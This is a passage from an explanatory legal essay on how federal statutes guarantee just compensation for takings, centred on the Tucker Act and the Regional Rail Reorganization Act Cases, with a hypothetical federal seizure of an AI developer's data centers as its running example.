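# How federal seizure statutes guarantee just compensation: the Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases, the Tucker Act and AI developers

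## What must the government provide when it takes private property?

A taking occurs when the United States government acquires private property or interferes with it so severely that the Fifth Amendment requires payment. The government must then pay the owner just compensation, which is usually the property's fair market value on the day of the taking, plus interest if payment is late. Most federal takings are small, such as a strip of farmland for a levee or a field beside an air base, but a few are very large. In the 1970s Congress transferred the property of bankrupt northeastern railroads to a new company, Conrail. A federal takeover of a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) could cost more than any earlier taking. When Congress writes a statute for a taking that large, it can provide the owners' compensation in the statute or leave them to sue the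 United States for it afterwards.

### The right to payment and the power to pay

If Congress authorizes an agency to seize data centers and the agency seizes one worth $100 million, the United States owes the owner $100 million, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation". But under the Appropriations Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that permits officials to draw money for a stated purpose, and only Congress can pass one. Without it, the head of the agency cannot pay the owner, and a judge cannot order the Treasury to pay. Under sovereign immunity, nobody may sue the government without its consent, so no court can give judgment against the United States for the debt unless Congress has consented.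 If Congress has neither appropriated the money nor consented to suit, the owner has a constitutional right to $100 million but no way to collect it.

Congress has consented to suits against the United States in stages. In *Crozier v. Fried. Krupp Aktiengesellschaft* (1912), a U.S. Supreme Court case about gun patents, government counsel listed acts of 1855, 1863 and 1887, and a narrower one of 1910 for patent owners. The act of 1887, the Tucker Act, is now 28 U.S.C. 1491 and is still the main basis for these suits. It lets people sue the United States for money on claims founded on the Constitution, a statute or a contract. A claim of $10,000 or less can go to a federal district court, but the data center's owner would go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, the successor of the Court of Claims. The Tucker Act does not appropriate money for judgments; a permanent appropriation,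 the Judgment Fund, now pays most of them.

The government's consent to be sued affects whether the seizure itself is valid. The Justice Department made this argument in its *Brief For The Federal Respondents* in *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, a case from the Supreme Court's 1989 term about a disused Vermont railway line that the city of Burlington wanted as a trail. It argued that the Fifth Amendment prohibits taking property only when the owner is not compensated. A taking is therefore valid if the owner has a working procedure for getting the money, and an owner who has not yet used that procedure has no claim. The Court changed part of that theory in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), holding that the owner's claim arises at the moment of the taking, not after a failed attempt to collect. But it kept the rule that courts will not block a taking when the owner can sue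 for compensation.

### Direct and inverse condemnation

A court can set the price of the data center in two kinds of case. In direct condemnation, the agency asks a federal district court to transfer the property and decide what the United States must pay. Sovereign immunity is not an obstacle because the government is the one suing. In inverse condemnation, the agency takes the property without suing, and the owner must sue under the Tucker Act and prove both that a taking happened and what the property was worth.

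Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932) that an owner who sues under the Tucker Act gets the same compensation that a condemnation case would have produced. An agency that files for condemnation first tells the owner what it is taking and puts the price before a judge. If it instead occupies a building without filing, the owner has to bring the lawsuit and wait for payment while the agency holds the building.

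### Authorization, appropriation and obligation

Federal funding involves several steps. An authorization permits an agency to act and often recommends a limit on what Congress should later spend on the activity, but it is the appropriation that releases money. An obligation legally commits the government to pay, now or later. Officials can create one by signing a contract, placing an order or taking someone's property.

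The amounts Congress authorizes and appropriates for a seizure can differ from the compensation the government owes. Suppose Congress authorizes the seizure of the data center and a later appropriation of up to $80 million to pay for it. The next year's spending act provides $60 million. The agency takes the building, and a court finds that it was worth $100 million. The United States owes the full $100 million, because neither the authorization nor the appropriation can lower the compensation the Constitution requires. Whether the agency's officials broke the law by committing more money than Congress had appropriated is a separate question. The appropriation leaves the owner $40 million short, which raises the question of whether Congress had to provide for the full amount before the agency entered the building.

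The older Supreme Court cases concern what must be in place for the owner on the day the owner loses possession.

### Cherokee Nation and the double deposit

The U.S. Supreme Court set the standard in *Cherokee Nation v. Southern Kansas Railway Company* (1890). In 1884 Congress had given a Kansas railway company a right of way through the Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma. Congress offered the tribes a flat allowance per mile. A tribe that refused it could have three disinterested referees appointed by the President assess the compensation. Either side could then go to court within 90 days for a new trial on the amount. Once a case was in court, the company had to deposit double the referees' award with the court before it could enter the land and build.

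The Cherokee Nation refused the allowance. The referees inspected the line in 1886 and awarded $93 a mile for 35.5 miles of main line and $36 a mile for a branch of about 112.5 miles, or $7,352.94 in all. The Nation put the value at $500 a mile, or about $74,000, and sued to stop the railway altogether. It argued mainly that, as a sovereign, it alone held the power of eminent domain (the power to take property for public use) within its borders. The Court rejected this argument, using the language of wardship and "pupilage" that it then applied to Indian nations, and sent the case back for a trial on the amount of compensation.

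The Nation also objected that Congress had let the railway enter before the owner was paid. Justice John Marshall Harlan answered that the Constitution does not require payment in advance, but that before anyone disturbs the occupancy, the owner must have "reasonable, certain, and adequate provision for obtaining compensation". The double deposit met that test, as did the rule about title, on which Harlan relied heavily. The railway could lay track during the trial, but the land stayed the Nation's until the railway had paid the final price. If the jury awarded more than the deposit, the railway had to pay the difference or become a trespasser, liable for damages for its use of the land in the meantime. The railway had offered to deposit about $14,706, and Harlan noted that it had to actually deposit the money before it could lawfully enter.

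On the same terms, if Congress allowed a private company to take over the $100 million data center and referees valued the building correctly, the company would have to deposit $200 million with a court before entering. The owner would keep title until the company had paid in full.

This security is strong but incomplete. The deposit offered covered about a fifth of what the Nation said its land was worth, and the Nation pointed out that the company might go bankrupt before the trial ended. Harlan replied that "absolute certainty in such matters is impracticable", and that the Court had to presume that double an award by disinterested referees would be ample. So "certain" in the 1890 formula did not mean absolutely certain, even where a railway company of unknown solvency owed the money.

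### A city's credit and the pledge of the United States

There is less concern that a government will disappear before it pays, and the U.S. Supreme Court stopped requiring deposits once a public body owed the money. The Court stated this most clearly in *Joslin Manufacturing Company v. City of Providence* (1923). Rhode Island had empowered Providence to take land and water rights along a branch of the Pawtuxet River for its water supply. The owners who sued had cotton mills, an electricity business and a house in the area. Title passed to the city as soon as it filed a description of the property with the local clerk, before it had paid or offered to pay anything. The city could then lease out some of the land and pull down buildings that were in the way.

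The Court upheld all of this. Justice George Sutherland wrote that compensation need not come before the taking or with it, so long as the public body pledges its faith and credit to a reasonably prompt valuation and payment, and there is "adequate provision for enforcing the pledge". Rhode Island had provided both. For a year, the city could not take possession without the owner's consent. An owner who disagreed about the price could have a jury or a commission set it, and could enforce a judgment against the city by execution, the ordinary court process for seizing a debtor's assets.

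That last protection has no federal equivalent. Government counsel in *Crozier* pointed out to the Court that the United States' immunity from legal process also covers its property. A mill owner with an unpaid judgment could go after Providence's assets, but the data center's owner cannot have federal assets seized. Enforcing a judgment against the United States ultimately depends on Congress appropriating the money.

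In *Crozier* the Supreme Court accepted a right to sue for compensation as sufficient when the government takes a license to use patents. Krupp, the German arms maker, owned American patents on guns and gun carriages. In 1907 it sued General William Crozier, the army's chief of ordnance, to stop the army's arsenals from making field guns that it said used its inventions. At the time, a patent owner could sue the United States only on an express or implied contract, not for infringement alone. While the case was on its way to the Supreme Court, Congress passed the act of 1910, which let patent owners recover "reasonable compensation" in the Court of Claims. The Court read the act as a lawful way of taking a license to use the patents, so Krupp could no longer get an injunction but could seek compensation in the Court of Claims.

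Congress appropriated no money for Krupp in the 1910 act. Chief Justice Edward White found it sufficient that the act plainly implied a pledge by the government "to appropriate for and pay the compensation" once the court had set the amount. The provision for payment that Harlan had wanted in place beforehand could therefore be a promise to appropriate the money later. The Court went no further than this before 1974 on whether Congress must provide the funds when it authorizes a taking.

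White confined the *Crozier* ruling "strictly" to the needs of national defense and to patents, which are intangible and which the government may infringe by accident while doing essential work. He added that even this limited ruling was possibly unnecessary, because Krupp's lawyers had never argued that the Court of Claims was an inadequate place to seek payment. A ruling on an uncontested point, limited to one kind of property, would normally be a weak precedent. But Sutherland cited *Crozier* in a 1923 case about mills and reservoirs, and Brandeis cited it in a 1932 case about farmland, and neither repeated White's limits.

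### Why a court will not stop the taking

A Louisiana man named Kincaid owned 160 acres of farmland in the Boeuf Basin, west of the Mississippi. Under the Mississippi River Flood Control Act of 1928, the government planned to turn the basin into a floodway 10 to 20 miles wide, with levees along its sides. Construction would take about ten years. Under the plan, an extraordinary flood could send 1,250,000 cubic feet of water a second through the basin, compared with the record of about 450,000 in 1927. Kincaid valued the farm at $9,000 and said the plan had already made it impossible to sell or borrow against. The government had not filed a condemnation case. The district court agreed with Kincaid that this was unlawful and enjoined construction of the floodway until the government acquired his land or the right to flood it.

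In *Hurley*, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the injunction without deciding whether the government had taken anything. Brandeis assumed that it had, and that the statute required it to condemn the land first. Even so, the only illegality Kincaid could point to was the failure to pay him. He could remedy that by suing under the Tucker Act, and an injunction is available only to someone who has no adequate remedy in money.

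The result is the same for a data center as for the farm. If the agency arrives without having filed a condemnation case and the owner asks a judge to keep it out, the judge will refuse and direct the owner to the Court of Federal Claims. But Kincaid had conceded that the act was valid and that the officials had authority under it to take his land. An owner who denies that Congress authorized the seizure at all has a different complaint, which money does not resolve, and *Hurley* gives the government much less help against it.

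The U.S. Supreme Court's *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co* (1940) extended the reasoning to people who work for the government. A contractor improving navigation on the Missouri River had built dikes that turned the current toward the Nebraska bank and used its steamboats' paddle wheels to speed up the erosion. The river washed away perhaps 95 acres of the Yearsleys' land. They sued the contractor and won at trial, but lost on appeal and then in the Supreme Court.

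Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that if the work amounted to a taking, the government "has impliedly promised to pay" for it and has allowed owners to sue for that payment in the Court of Claims. That remedy, he wrote, is as comprehensive as the constitutional requirement. He therefore concluded that any taking was within the government's power, that the contractor had only carried out the government's will, and that the Yearsleys had sued the wrong party.

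The implied promise is partly a fiction, since nobody in Washington had promised the Yearsleys anything. The idea comes from the period when courts needed a contract, real or constructive, to fit an owner's claim within the government's consent to suit. GAO's *Private Property Shall Not Be Taken For Public Use Without Just Compensation* (1959), a memorandum from the congressional audit office that then settled many claims against the United States, still starts from that implied contract. The office would allow such a claim only where the evidence permitted a substantially accurate finding of the amount due, so an owner could expect little without going to court. A claim for a data center that its owner values at $100 million and its new occupant values at $70 million would not qualify.

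In 2026, the Supreme Court clarified the limits of this protection for contractors. It unanimously held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defense to liability but not immunity from being sued, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). A company that the agency hired to run the seized data center could therefore defeat the owner's claim at trial by showing that it did what the government lawfully directed. If the judge rejected that defense before trial, the company would have to wait for a final judgment to appeal.

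### A right to sue is not money in hand

Kincaid's lawyers told the Court that the guarantee of compensation was "of so high and sacred a character" that judges should restrain any threatened breach of it, whatever other remedies the owner had. Their objection is serious. After losing the data center, the owner has no customers but must still make a loan payment at the end of the month and pay lawyers a retainer. To meet these bills, the owner has a claim that may take years to become a judgment, against a debtor whose assets no court can seize.

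Part of the objection concerns delay, for which the Court has allowed additional compensation. In *Phelps v. United States* (1927), an owner whose leased property the government had used asked for an extra sum because the money had come years late. A statute barred interest on claims against the United States before judgment, but the Supreme Court allowed the extra sum because payment years afterwards without it would not be just compensation. If the data center case takes four years and the court applies simple interest at 5 percent, the owner ends up with $120 million. In principle, that makes up for the delay, but it doesn't help an owner who cannot borrow in the meantime, and none of these cases provides a remedy for that.

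An owner who sues for compensation may also lose. In *United States v. Sponenbarger* (1939), another landowner in the Boeuf Floodway brought a Tucker Act suit, as Brandeis had told Kincaid to do, over land in Desha County, Arkansas. The Supreme Court held that the government had not taken her property, and she got nothing. Whether a future flood plan amounts to a taking is a hard question. The data center's owner faces less of this risk, because a federal agency that occupies and runs a building has clearly taken it. The owner's main risk is receiving too little compensation.

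The hardest question is what happens if Congress does not appropriate the money. When the Court decided *Crozier*, *Hurley* and *Yearsley*, most judgments against the United States still needed a fresh appropriation, so an owner who had won in court had to wait for Congress and could not compel it to pay. The Court treated compensation as a debt, trusted the United States to pay its debts, and went no further. That was a reasonable prediction, but it was a weaker assurance than Harlan required of the railway in 1890, when the owner had cash deposited in court and also kept the title.

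The pledge had also not been tested on a large claim. The farm was worth $9,000 by its owner's account, and the Yearsleys had lost about 95 acres. Congress was unlikely to default on claims that small. In 1974 the pledge had to support the transfer of whole railroads, and a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* that a Tucker Act suit was adequate even for that.

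## What did the Supreme Court decide in the Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases?

In 1973 eight major railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were in bankruptcy. The largest, Penn Central, had formed in 1968 when the Pennsylvania Railroad and the New York Central merged, and it failed in June 1970. It had about 20,000 miles of track, which carried more than a fifth of all the freight cars loaded in the United States. From mid-1970 through 1973 it lost about $851 million.

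Earlier railroad bankruptcies had been easier to resolve because a typical bankrupt railroad made money on its trains but owed too much to its lenders. Under section 77 of the Bankruptcy Act, a judge could cut the debt and give the creditors new securities in exchange. Judge Henry Friendly (1974), in *In Re Penn Central Transportation Company*, explained that the northeastern railroads could not pay even their taxes and operating expenses. Early in 1973 Judge John Fullam, who supervised Penn Central's bankruptcy, warned that the railroad probably could not lawfully go on losing its creditors' money beyond October 1. Congress responded with the Regional Rail Reorganization Act (the Rail Act), which took effect on January 2, 1974.

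### How Congress planned to pay for the railroads

The Rail Act created two corporations. The United States Railway Association (USRA), a government body, would decide which lines to keep and write a Final System Plan for them. Conrail, a private for-profit company, would own and operate the lines. Two of the eight railroads stayed out because their judges found they could recover under ordinary bankruptcy law. Penn Central had 94 percent of the other six railroads' operating mileage.

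USRA had to send its plan to Congress by July 26, 1975, and the plan would take effect unless the House or the Senate rejected it within 60 days of session. USRA would then deliver the plan to a Special Court of three federal judges, over which Friendly presided. Conrail had 10 days to deposit its stock with that court, and the court had another 10 days to order the railroads' trustees to hand over the property. The Act forbade any court to block the transfer. The Special Court would decide what the property had been worth only after the transfer. One of the Act's main supporters in Congress expected this to take 5 to 10 years. Friendly wrote that this estimate had "horrified" the judges.

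In return, the bankrupt estates would receive Conrail stock and other Conrail securities, federally guaranteed USRA bonds, and unspecified "other benefits". USRA could have no more than $1.5 billion of guaranteed bonds outstanding, of which no more than $1 billion could go to Conrail. Conrail had to keep at least half of that $1 billion for repairing and modernizing the lines, which left at most $500 million for the estates. Only a joint resolution of Congress could raise these limits. For the period before the transfer, Congress authorized up to $85 million in emergency grants and $150 million in bonds for maintenance.

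If the Special Court found that an estate had received too little, it could redistribute the Conrail securities among the railroads. It could also order Conrail to hand over more securities, or more USRA bonds within the $500 million limit. If that was still not enough, it could enter a judgment for the difference against Conrail, but not against the United States. If an estate had received too much, the court had to order the excess returned.

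The judgment against Conrail was a poor remedy because the estates were going to own most of Conrail. Fullam called the remedy "essentially circuitous". If an estate held all of Conrail's stock and won a $700 million judgment against it, the estate would be collecting from a company it already owned, and its stock would lose about as much value as the estate gained in cash.

Everyone knew the bonds might not cover the price. Consultants working for Penn Central's trustees estimated that a 15,000-mile core of its system would bring $1.87 billion in liquidation, so the Conrail stock would have to be worth well over $1 billion to make up the difference. Experts disagreed sharply about Conrail's prospects. John Ingraham, a Citibank executive who testified for the creditors, projected that Conrail would run short of cash by its third year if operating expenses consumed 75 percent of its freight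 revenue. Gerald Fauth, a transportation expert for supporters of the Act, projected that annual profits would rise from $42.4 million in 1976 to $638.5 million in 1984. Friendly thought some of Ingraham's assumptions were too gloomy, but he also thought nobody could be certain of Fauth's results.

### The erosion taking and the conveyance taking

Insurance companies that held Penn Central's bonds, the trustee of the bankrupt New Haven railroad, and the holding company that owned Penn Central's stock sued to stop the Act. They claimed it took their property in two ways.

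The "erosion taking" concerned the period before the transfer. Until the Final System Plan took effect, a railroad could not drop a line without USRA's permission, and a state could also block the closure if its objection was reasonable. Penn Central therefore had to keep running trains at a loss. The losses created debts that ranked ahead of the bondholders' claims, which shrank their share of the estate. Earlier Supreme Court decisions let a railroad close if it could operate only at a loss, but required a bankrupt one to bear losses for a reasonable time while someone worked out a rescue. The creditors said that time was running out. The government at first denied that these losses could ever be a taking, but conceded in its reply brief that the forced operation could last too long if Congress kept rejecting plans.

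The "conveyance taking" was the transfer itself. The creditors argued that Congress was forcing them to exchange track, land and stations for stock in an untried company, and that the stock might be worth far less than the property. Even a fair price for this property would not necessarily have settled the erosion claim, because Conrail would never take some of the lines that were losing money.

### Why the district court ruled out a Tucker Act suit

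A three-judge district court in Pennsylvania decided the creditors' case, *Connecticut Gen. Ins. Corp. v. United States Ry. Ass'n*, in June 1974. Judge Aldisert (1974) found the conveyance claim premature because the bankruptcy court, Congress and the Special Court all had to act before any transfer, but he found the erosion claim ready for decision. The government's lawyers conceded that if the losses became a taking and the creditors could not sue in the Court of Claims, the Act would be unconstitutional as applied to them.

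The United States, which usually resists claims against itself, argued that the creditors could sue it, while most of the creditors argued that they could not. If they could not sue, they could stop the Act altogether.

Aldisert agreed with the creditors. Courts strictly interpret the government's consent to be sued, and he found no consent to this suit in the Rail Act. Congress had capped each of the main funds, and, citing the Appropriations Clause, he took those caps as the limit of what the United States had agreed to pay. Congress had also laid out the court proceedings in detail without mentioning the Court of Claims.

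He gave particular weight to an exchange on the House floor in December 1973 between two managers of the bill, Dan Kuykendall and Brock Adams. Kuykendall recalled earlier fears that a federal court would have "the key to the Treasury" and asked how the bill prevented that. Adams answered that there was a definite limit on the total and that Congress would have to approve anything more. Kuykendall then asked him to confirm that no federal court could charge the taxpayers or Congress for the creditors' judgments, and Adams did.

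Aldisert wrote that allowing a Tucker Act suit after such assurances would be "judicial legislation on a grand, if not arrogant, scale". The court barred USRA from certifying a plan to the Special Court, which stopped the transfer. Fullam, another judge on the panel, agreed about what Congress had intended. He also doubted that a Tucker Act suit would be adequate even if available, because the creditors would have to go through the Rail Act's lengthy procedures and then start again in another court. Some of the New Haven's creditors had already waited more than ten years for their money.

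### The Special Court disagrees

The same question reached the Special Court that summer, in appeals from the judges who supervised the separate bankruptcies. In September 1974 Friendly agreed with much of the creditors' case. He wrote that the remedies against Conrail were inadequate, and that he would have had to find the whole process unfair if the creditors could not sue under the Tucker Act. He concluded that Congress had left that suit available, but called the point "close".

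Friendly could not be sure that the Court of Claims would accept this. Every federal court examines its own jurisdiction, and the Court of Claims now had two conflicting rulings before it. If it sided with the district court, the creditors would lose their railroads and then find they could not sue. He therefore suspended his order until the Supreme Court had ruled.

The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case in October 1974 and reversed the district court on December 16, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote the majority opinion and relied heavily on Friendly's opinion. The Court decided the main conveyance issues as well as the erosion claim, because the transfer was now virtually certain and would in practice be irreversible. It left the values of the railroads and the Conrail stock for later.

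### Whether Congress had withdrawn the remedy

The district court had looked for evidence that Congress meant to let the creditors sue. Brennan instead asked whether Congress had withdrawn their existing right to sue under the Tucker Act, which already covered claims for uncompensated takings, whether or not the government meant to take anything. If a seizure statute did not mention the Court of Claims, an owner could therefore sue under Brennan's approach but not under the district court's.

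In a footnote, he added the condition that Congress must have authorized the taking, expressly or by necessary implication. If an official seized a data center without that authority, this line of cases would not give the owner a Tucker Act claim. The Rail Act plainly authorized the transfer, so the railroads met the condition.

Brennan then considered the evidence that Congress had withdrawn the remedy. He reasoned that the spending ceilings were at least as consistent with Congress being so sure it had provided enough that it never thought about a further suit. The House committee had written that the payment provisions were "more than adequate" to give the creditors everything they could constitutionally claim. The clause about returning excess payments also suggested that Congress was more worried about paying too much than too little. Friendly had added that Congress would be in a "morally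 indefensible position" if it reclaimed overpayments but refused to make up underpayments.

Section 601 of the Rail Act supported the same conclusion. It listed laws that would give way to the new plan, including the antitrust laws, the Interstate Commerce Act, the Bankruptcy Act and part of the National Environmental Policy Act. Friendly counted ten other sections that made various statutes inapplicable. Brennan inferred that Congress had not considered withdrawing the Tucker Act remedy, because it had dealt so carefully with conflicting laws and never mentioned that Act.

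His treatment of the House exchange is less convincing. He read it as concerning only the judgment against Conrail and the powers of the Special Court. Kuykendall did begin with that judgment, but he ended by asking whether there was any way to "assess the Congress for the money", and Adams agreed that there was none. Members who heard this would probably have understood that the bill capped what the government would have to pay.

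Brennan also quoted Adams, who spoke for a group of 36 representatives at the Supreme Court's oral argument. When a justice asked whether the Tucker Act would be available if the government held a railroad too long, Adams replied, "Of course. We did not repeal the Tucker Act." But his answer proves little under the rule Brennan had just stated, that remarks made after a law's passage cannot change what Congress meant when it passed the law.

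Brennan concluded that, even in light of this history, the Act was at most ambiguous, and he used two rules of interpretation to decide the question. First, courts do not read a new statute as repealing part of an older one if both can operate. The Rail Act and the Tucker Act could both operate, because the Special Court could distribute the stock and bonds and the Court of Claims could then award any cash still due. Second, if one reading of an ambiguous statute would make it unconstitutional, courts prefer a reading that would not. Brennan saw "grave doubts" about whether the Rail Act would be valid without a Tucker Act suit.

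The decision rested mainly on these rules. Friendly had admitted that the district court's reading "might be somewhat more natural", but did not think that was enough. Under this approach, a court must keep the Tucker Act suit available unless Congress has clearly shown that it wanted to remove it.

### *Lynch v. United States*

The closest precedent was a 1934 case about soldiers' insurance. During the First World War the government sold servicemen term insurance, and the War Risk Insurance Act let policyholders and their beneficiaries sue in federal district court if the government refused to pay. In 1933, during the Depression, Congress repealed "all laws granting or pertaining to" this insurance to save money. Beneficiaries of two dead policyholders sued anyway, and the lower courts dismissed their cases.

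The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, in an opinion by Brandeis. A policy was a contract, so the holder had a property right that Congress could not simply cancel. Brandeis accepted that Congress could still withdraw its consent to be sued, but he rejected the government's suggestion that the repeal had at least done that. Congress had tried to abolish the debt, and nothing showed that it would have wanted to close the courts to the beneficiaries if the debt survived, so they could sue.

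Friendly applied this reasoning to the railroads, and Brennan followed him. The Rail Act had no separate provision about the Tucker Act, and nothing showed that Congress would have wanted to block a Tucker Act suit if the Rail Act turned out to take property without full payment.

Government lawyers had relied more on *Hurley*, the floodway case. Congress had written in the Flood Control Act that "no liability of any kind" would attach to the United States for flood damage, yet Brandeis had still told Kincaid to sue under the Tucker Act. The lawyers argued from this that even an express refusal of liability did not remove the Tucker Act remedy. Friendly found from the legislative history that Congress had not aimed the clause at land the project itself would flood. *Lynch* was better support because Congress had actually tried to cancel the debt in that case.

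### How a later suit repaired the Act

The creditors next argued that a Tucker Act suit, even if available, could not cure an Act that paid them in stock, transferred the property before anyone had valued it, and gave them no prior hearing on its price. The Supreme Court answered all three objections by pointing to the cash award that a Tucker Act suit could provide.

Brennan justified payment in stock by treating the Rail Act as a bankruptcy law. Courts had long made a bankrupt company's creditors accept new securities for their old claims, as long as the securities were worth as much as the creditors were entitled to. Congress could do the same with Conrail stock. If the stock was worth too little, the Court of Claims would award the shortfall in cash. For example, if an estate's property was worth $1.87 billion and the estate received $500 million in bonds and stock worth $600 million,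 it could sue for the missing $770 million, plus interest from the day of the transfer.

The New Haven's creditors had good reason to want such a guarantee. When their railroad joined Penn Central, Penn Central paid partly in its own stock, valued at $87.50 a share. The judge had required an underwriting provision, which in effect guaranteed that the shares would reach that price at some point within ten years. Penn Central then went bankrupt. Brennan wrote that the Tucker Act suit served the same purpose as that guarantee, except that the United States would now back it.

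The transfer before valuation was a harder problem, and Brennan acknowledged that it set the Rail Act apart from other bankruptcy laws. Ordinarily a judge finds that creditors will receive fair value before the property changes hands. Here the Special Court had to order the transfer without knowing whether Conrail could pay enough. If it could not, the shortfall would "indeed be a taking", even in a bankruptcy. The Tucker Act suit ensured that the United States would be liable for that shortfall, though it did not make the missing finding unnecessary in principle.

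Brennan's answer on due process followed from this, though it also depended partly on who the creditors were. They wanted to be rid of the railroads sooner than the Act allowed, so their only interest was in the price, which a court could determine later. He added that requiring a hearing first might delay the transfer until it was too late to save rail service. The owner of a profitable data center would want to keep the building. A court could still accept that the seizure was urgent, but it could not say that the owner had only money at stake.

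### Footnotes 35 and 36

The creditors also objected that Congress might refuse to appropriate the money after they had won, an objection *Crozier* and *Hurley* had left unanswered. Brennan replied in footnote 35 by quoting Justice John Marshall Harlan, the grandson of the Harlan who wrote *Cherokee Nation*, who had said in a 1962 case that the Court of Claims could "rely on the good faith of the United States". In the same footnote, Brennan answered the complaint that the remedy came too late by noting that interest runs from the date of the taking. He also rejected the complaint that the valuation was too complex for the Court of Claims.

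In the footnote, Brennan treated the risk as too small to make the remedy inadequate. He did not explain what an owner could do if Congress refused to pay, or discuss whether Congress would be as reliable when the judgment ran to billions of dollars. He also never directly answered the district court's Appropriations Clause argument, though his reasoning implies that a court can determine the debt and leave the payment to Congress.

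Footnote 36 supports the opposite conclusion. The creditors argued that the Fifth Amendment required cash, so the Tucker Act suit would have to cover the railroads' entire value. Brennan conceded that such a suit might conflict with the Rail Act. In the footnote he wrote that it would be "exceedingly irresponsible" to leave the matter to a later case in the Court of Claims. Congress might prefer to abandon the Act if it had to pay the whole price in cash, and it needed to know before the transfer whether it did.

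The majority would therefore assume only so much about Congress. A Congress that had set up a payment scheme would probably make up a shortfall, but it might not have agreed to buy the railroads outright for cash when it had planned to pay mostly in stock. The warning applies most directly to a statute that, like the Rail Act, chooses a cheaper form of payment. If Congress authorizes a seizure and says nothing about payment, a cash award would not contradict any scheme it chose. Even so, the footnote is a reason for Congress to estimate the full cost before the government takes the property.

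### What the Court left open

Since the Rail Act was valid as a bankruptcy law, Brennan did not decide whether Congress could pay in securities under an ordinary condemnation statute. But he wrote that it was "extremely questionable" whether the whole price would have to be in cash even then. Earlier opinions had said that an owner must receive the full equivalent in money, but nobody in those cases had offered anything else. Courts had also long counted some benefits to an owner's remaining land as part of the compensation. If a new federal road takes a strip worth $100,000 and raises the value of the rest of the farm by $30,000, the owner may be due only $70,000 in cash.

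These remarks did not decide the question. Fullam had called the use of stock "extremely suspect" if the Act was really an exercise of eminent domain, and Brennan relied on the bankruptcy power, which does not cover a solvent company. A statute that paid the data center's owner in shares of a new government-backed company would therefore raise a question that the Supreme Court expressly declined to settle in 1974.

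The Court said that Congress may not fix the final amount of compensation, or a binding formula for it, because courts decide what the Constitution requires. It did not read that rule as preventing Congress from choosing the form of payment. It left the Special Court to decide the method of valuation and whether up to $250 million that Conrail would receive for labor costs counted as a benefit to the estates. The Court held that the owners could sue if a taking occurred, but it did not find that one had.

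### Does the majority answer the dissent?

Justice William O. Douglas dissented because he thought the Court had saved the Act by rewriting it. He called the transfer a fraudulent conveyance, the term for moving a debtor's property out of its creditors' reach, and considered the Conrail stock "only token payment". The majority rejected his argument that the Act broke the constitutional rule that bankruptcy laws be uniform throughout the country. Justice Potter Stewart dissented separately in one sentence, substantially for the reasons Douglas gave about the Tucker Act.

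Douglas argued that the suit did not fit the procedure Congress had designed. Congress had sent "all judicial proceedings" about the plan to one court, set short deadlines and allowed a single appeal, which the Supreme Court was supposed to dismiss within seven days if hearing it would cause delay. It would be strange to do all that and then allow a second lawsuit over the price in the Court of Claims. The majority has a good answer, though Brennan did not put it in these terms. The deadlines were meant to get Conrail running quickly, and a lawsuit over money after the transfer would not delay its trains.

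Douglas's evidence about the ceilings is harder to dismiss. In an earlier House debate, Adams had considered what would happen if the court set a higher value 5 or 10 years later. He said the only judgment would be against the new corporation, and the money would not come from taxpayers. Brennan did not mention this exchange. The Senate committee had also said it designed the bill to limit the direct cost to taxpayers. Douglas concluded that Congress had deliberately kept a "second look", so that if Conrail ended up owing a large judgment, Congress could then decide whether to help.

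Douglas's account of what members of Congress expected when they voted is more persuasive than the majority's. But the same members also said they intended to pay the constitutional minimum, and the two aims conflicted if the railroads were worth more than the bonds and stock. Douglas would have let the Act fail so that Congress could choose again, while the majority kept the Act and made the Treasury liable. Friendly had pointed out that if the Act failed, the creditors would have borne about two more years of forced losses, with no rescue plan at the end of them.

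Douglas also objected to how the majority used the rule about avoiding constitutional doubts. Courts had usually applied it to narrow a statute that might go too far. Here, he said, the majority used it to add a liability that Congress thought it had rejected. *Lynch* is a partial reply, because there too the Court let a suit against the Treasury proceed after Congress had tried to save money. The majority did not answer his example from 1935, when the Court struck down a farm bankruptcy law for taking property from mortgage lenders. Brandeis wrote that opinion, and he had written both *Hurley* and *Lynch* only a few years earlier. On the majority's reasoning, he could have upheld the law and sent the lenders to the Court of Claims.

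In 1974 a judgment of more than $100,000 still needed special action by Congress. Douglas accepted that Congress routinely paid such judgments, but he thought the railroads might cost "perhaps 10 or 12 billion" dollars. He did not show how he reached that figure. A study he cited valued Penn Central's assets at $13.6 billion for continued rail use but only $3.5 billion in liquidation. Even the lower value was about seven times the $500 million in bonds.

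Douglas complained that the creditors would depend on Congress choosing to pay, and also that the ruling deprived Congress of that choice. Both complaints can be true only in the limited sense that, after a judgment, Congress would be legally bound to pay but no court could force it to. Congress did eventually pay for the railroads, after years of argument over their value, but nobody could have known in 1974 that it would.

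Douglas quoted USRA's lawyers as saying that one searches the Rail Act "in vain" for a sentence denying the Court of Claims jurisdiction over takings under it. Congress could have written that sentence, and under *Lynch* a court would probably have had to read it as withdrawing the government's consent to be sued. But the government had conceded that unless the creditors could sue in the Court of Claims, the Act could not constitutionally force them to bear losses that amounted to a taking. A sentence protecting the Treasury from these suits might therefore have stopped the transfer to Conrail.

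## Which statutes close off a Tucker Act suit, and what follows if they do?

Congress seldom expressly bars owners from suing in the Court of Federal Claims. In most cases since 1974, lawyers have argued over clauses that Congress wrote for some other purpose, such as an arbitration procedure, a spending limit or a right of appeal. Courts have started from the rule in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* that a Tucker Act suit remains available unless Congress has clearly removed it. They have applied this rule firmly when the owner would otherwise have had no way to get compensation, but have been much readier to find the suit barred when Congress had provided another place to bring the claim.

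### Claims against Iran

In January 1981 President Jimmy Carter settled the hostage crisis with Iran in a deal that required the United States to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, was suing for about $3.4 million that it said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it. The firm argued that suspending its lawsuit took its property.

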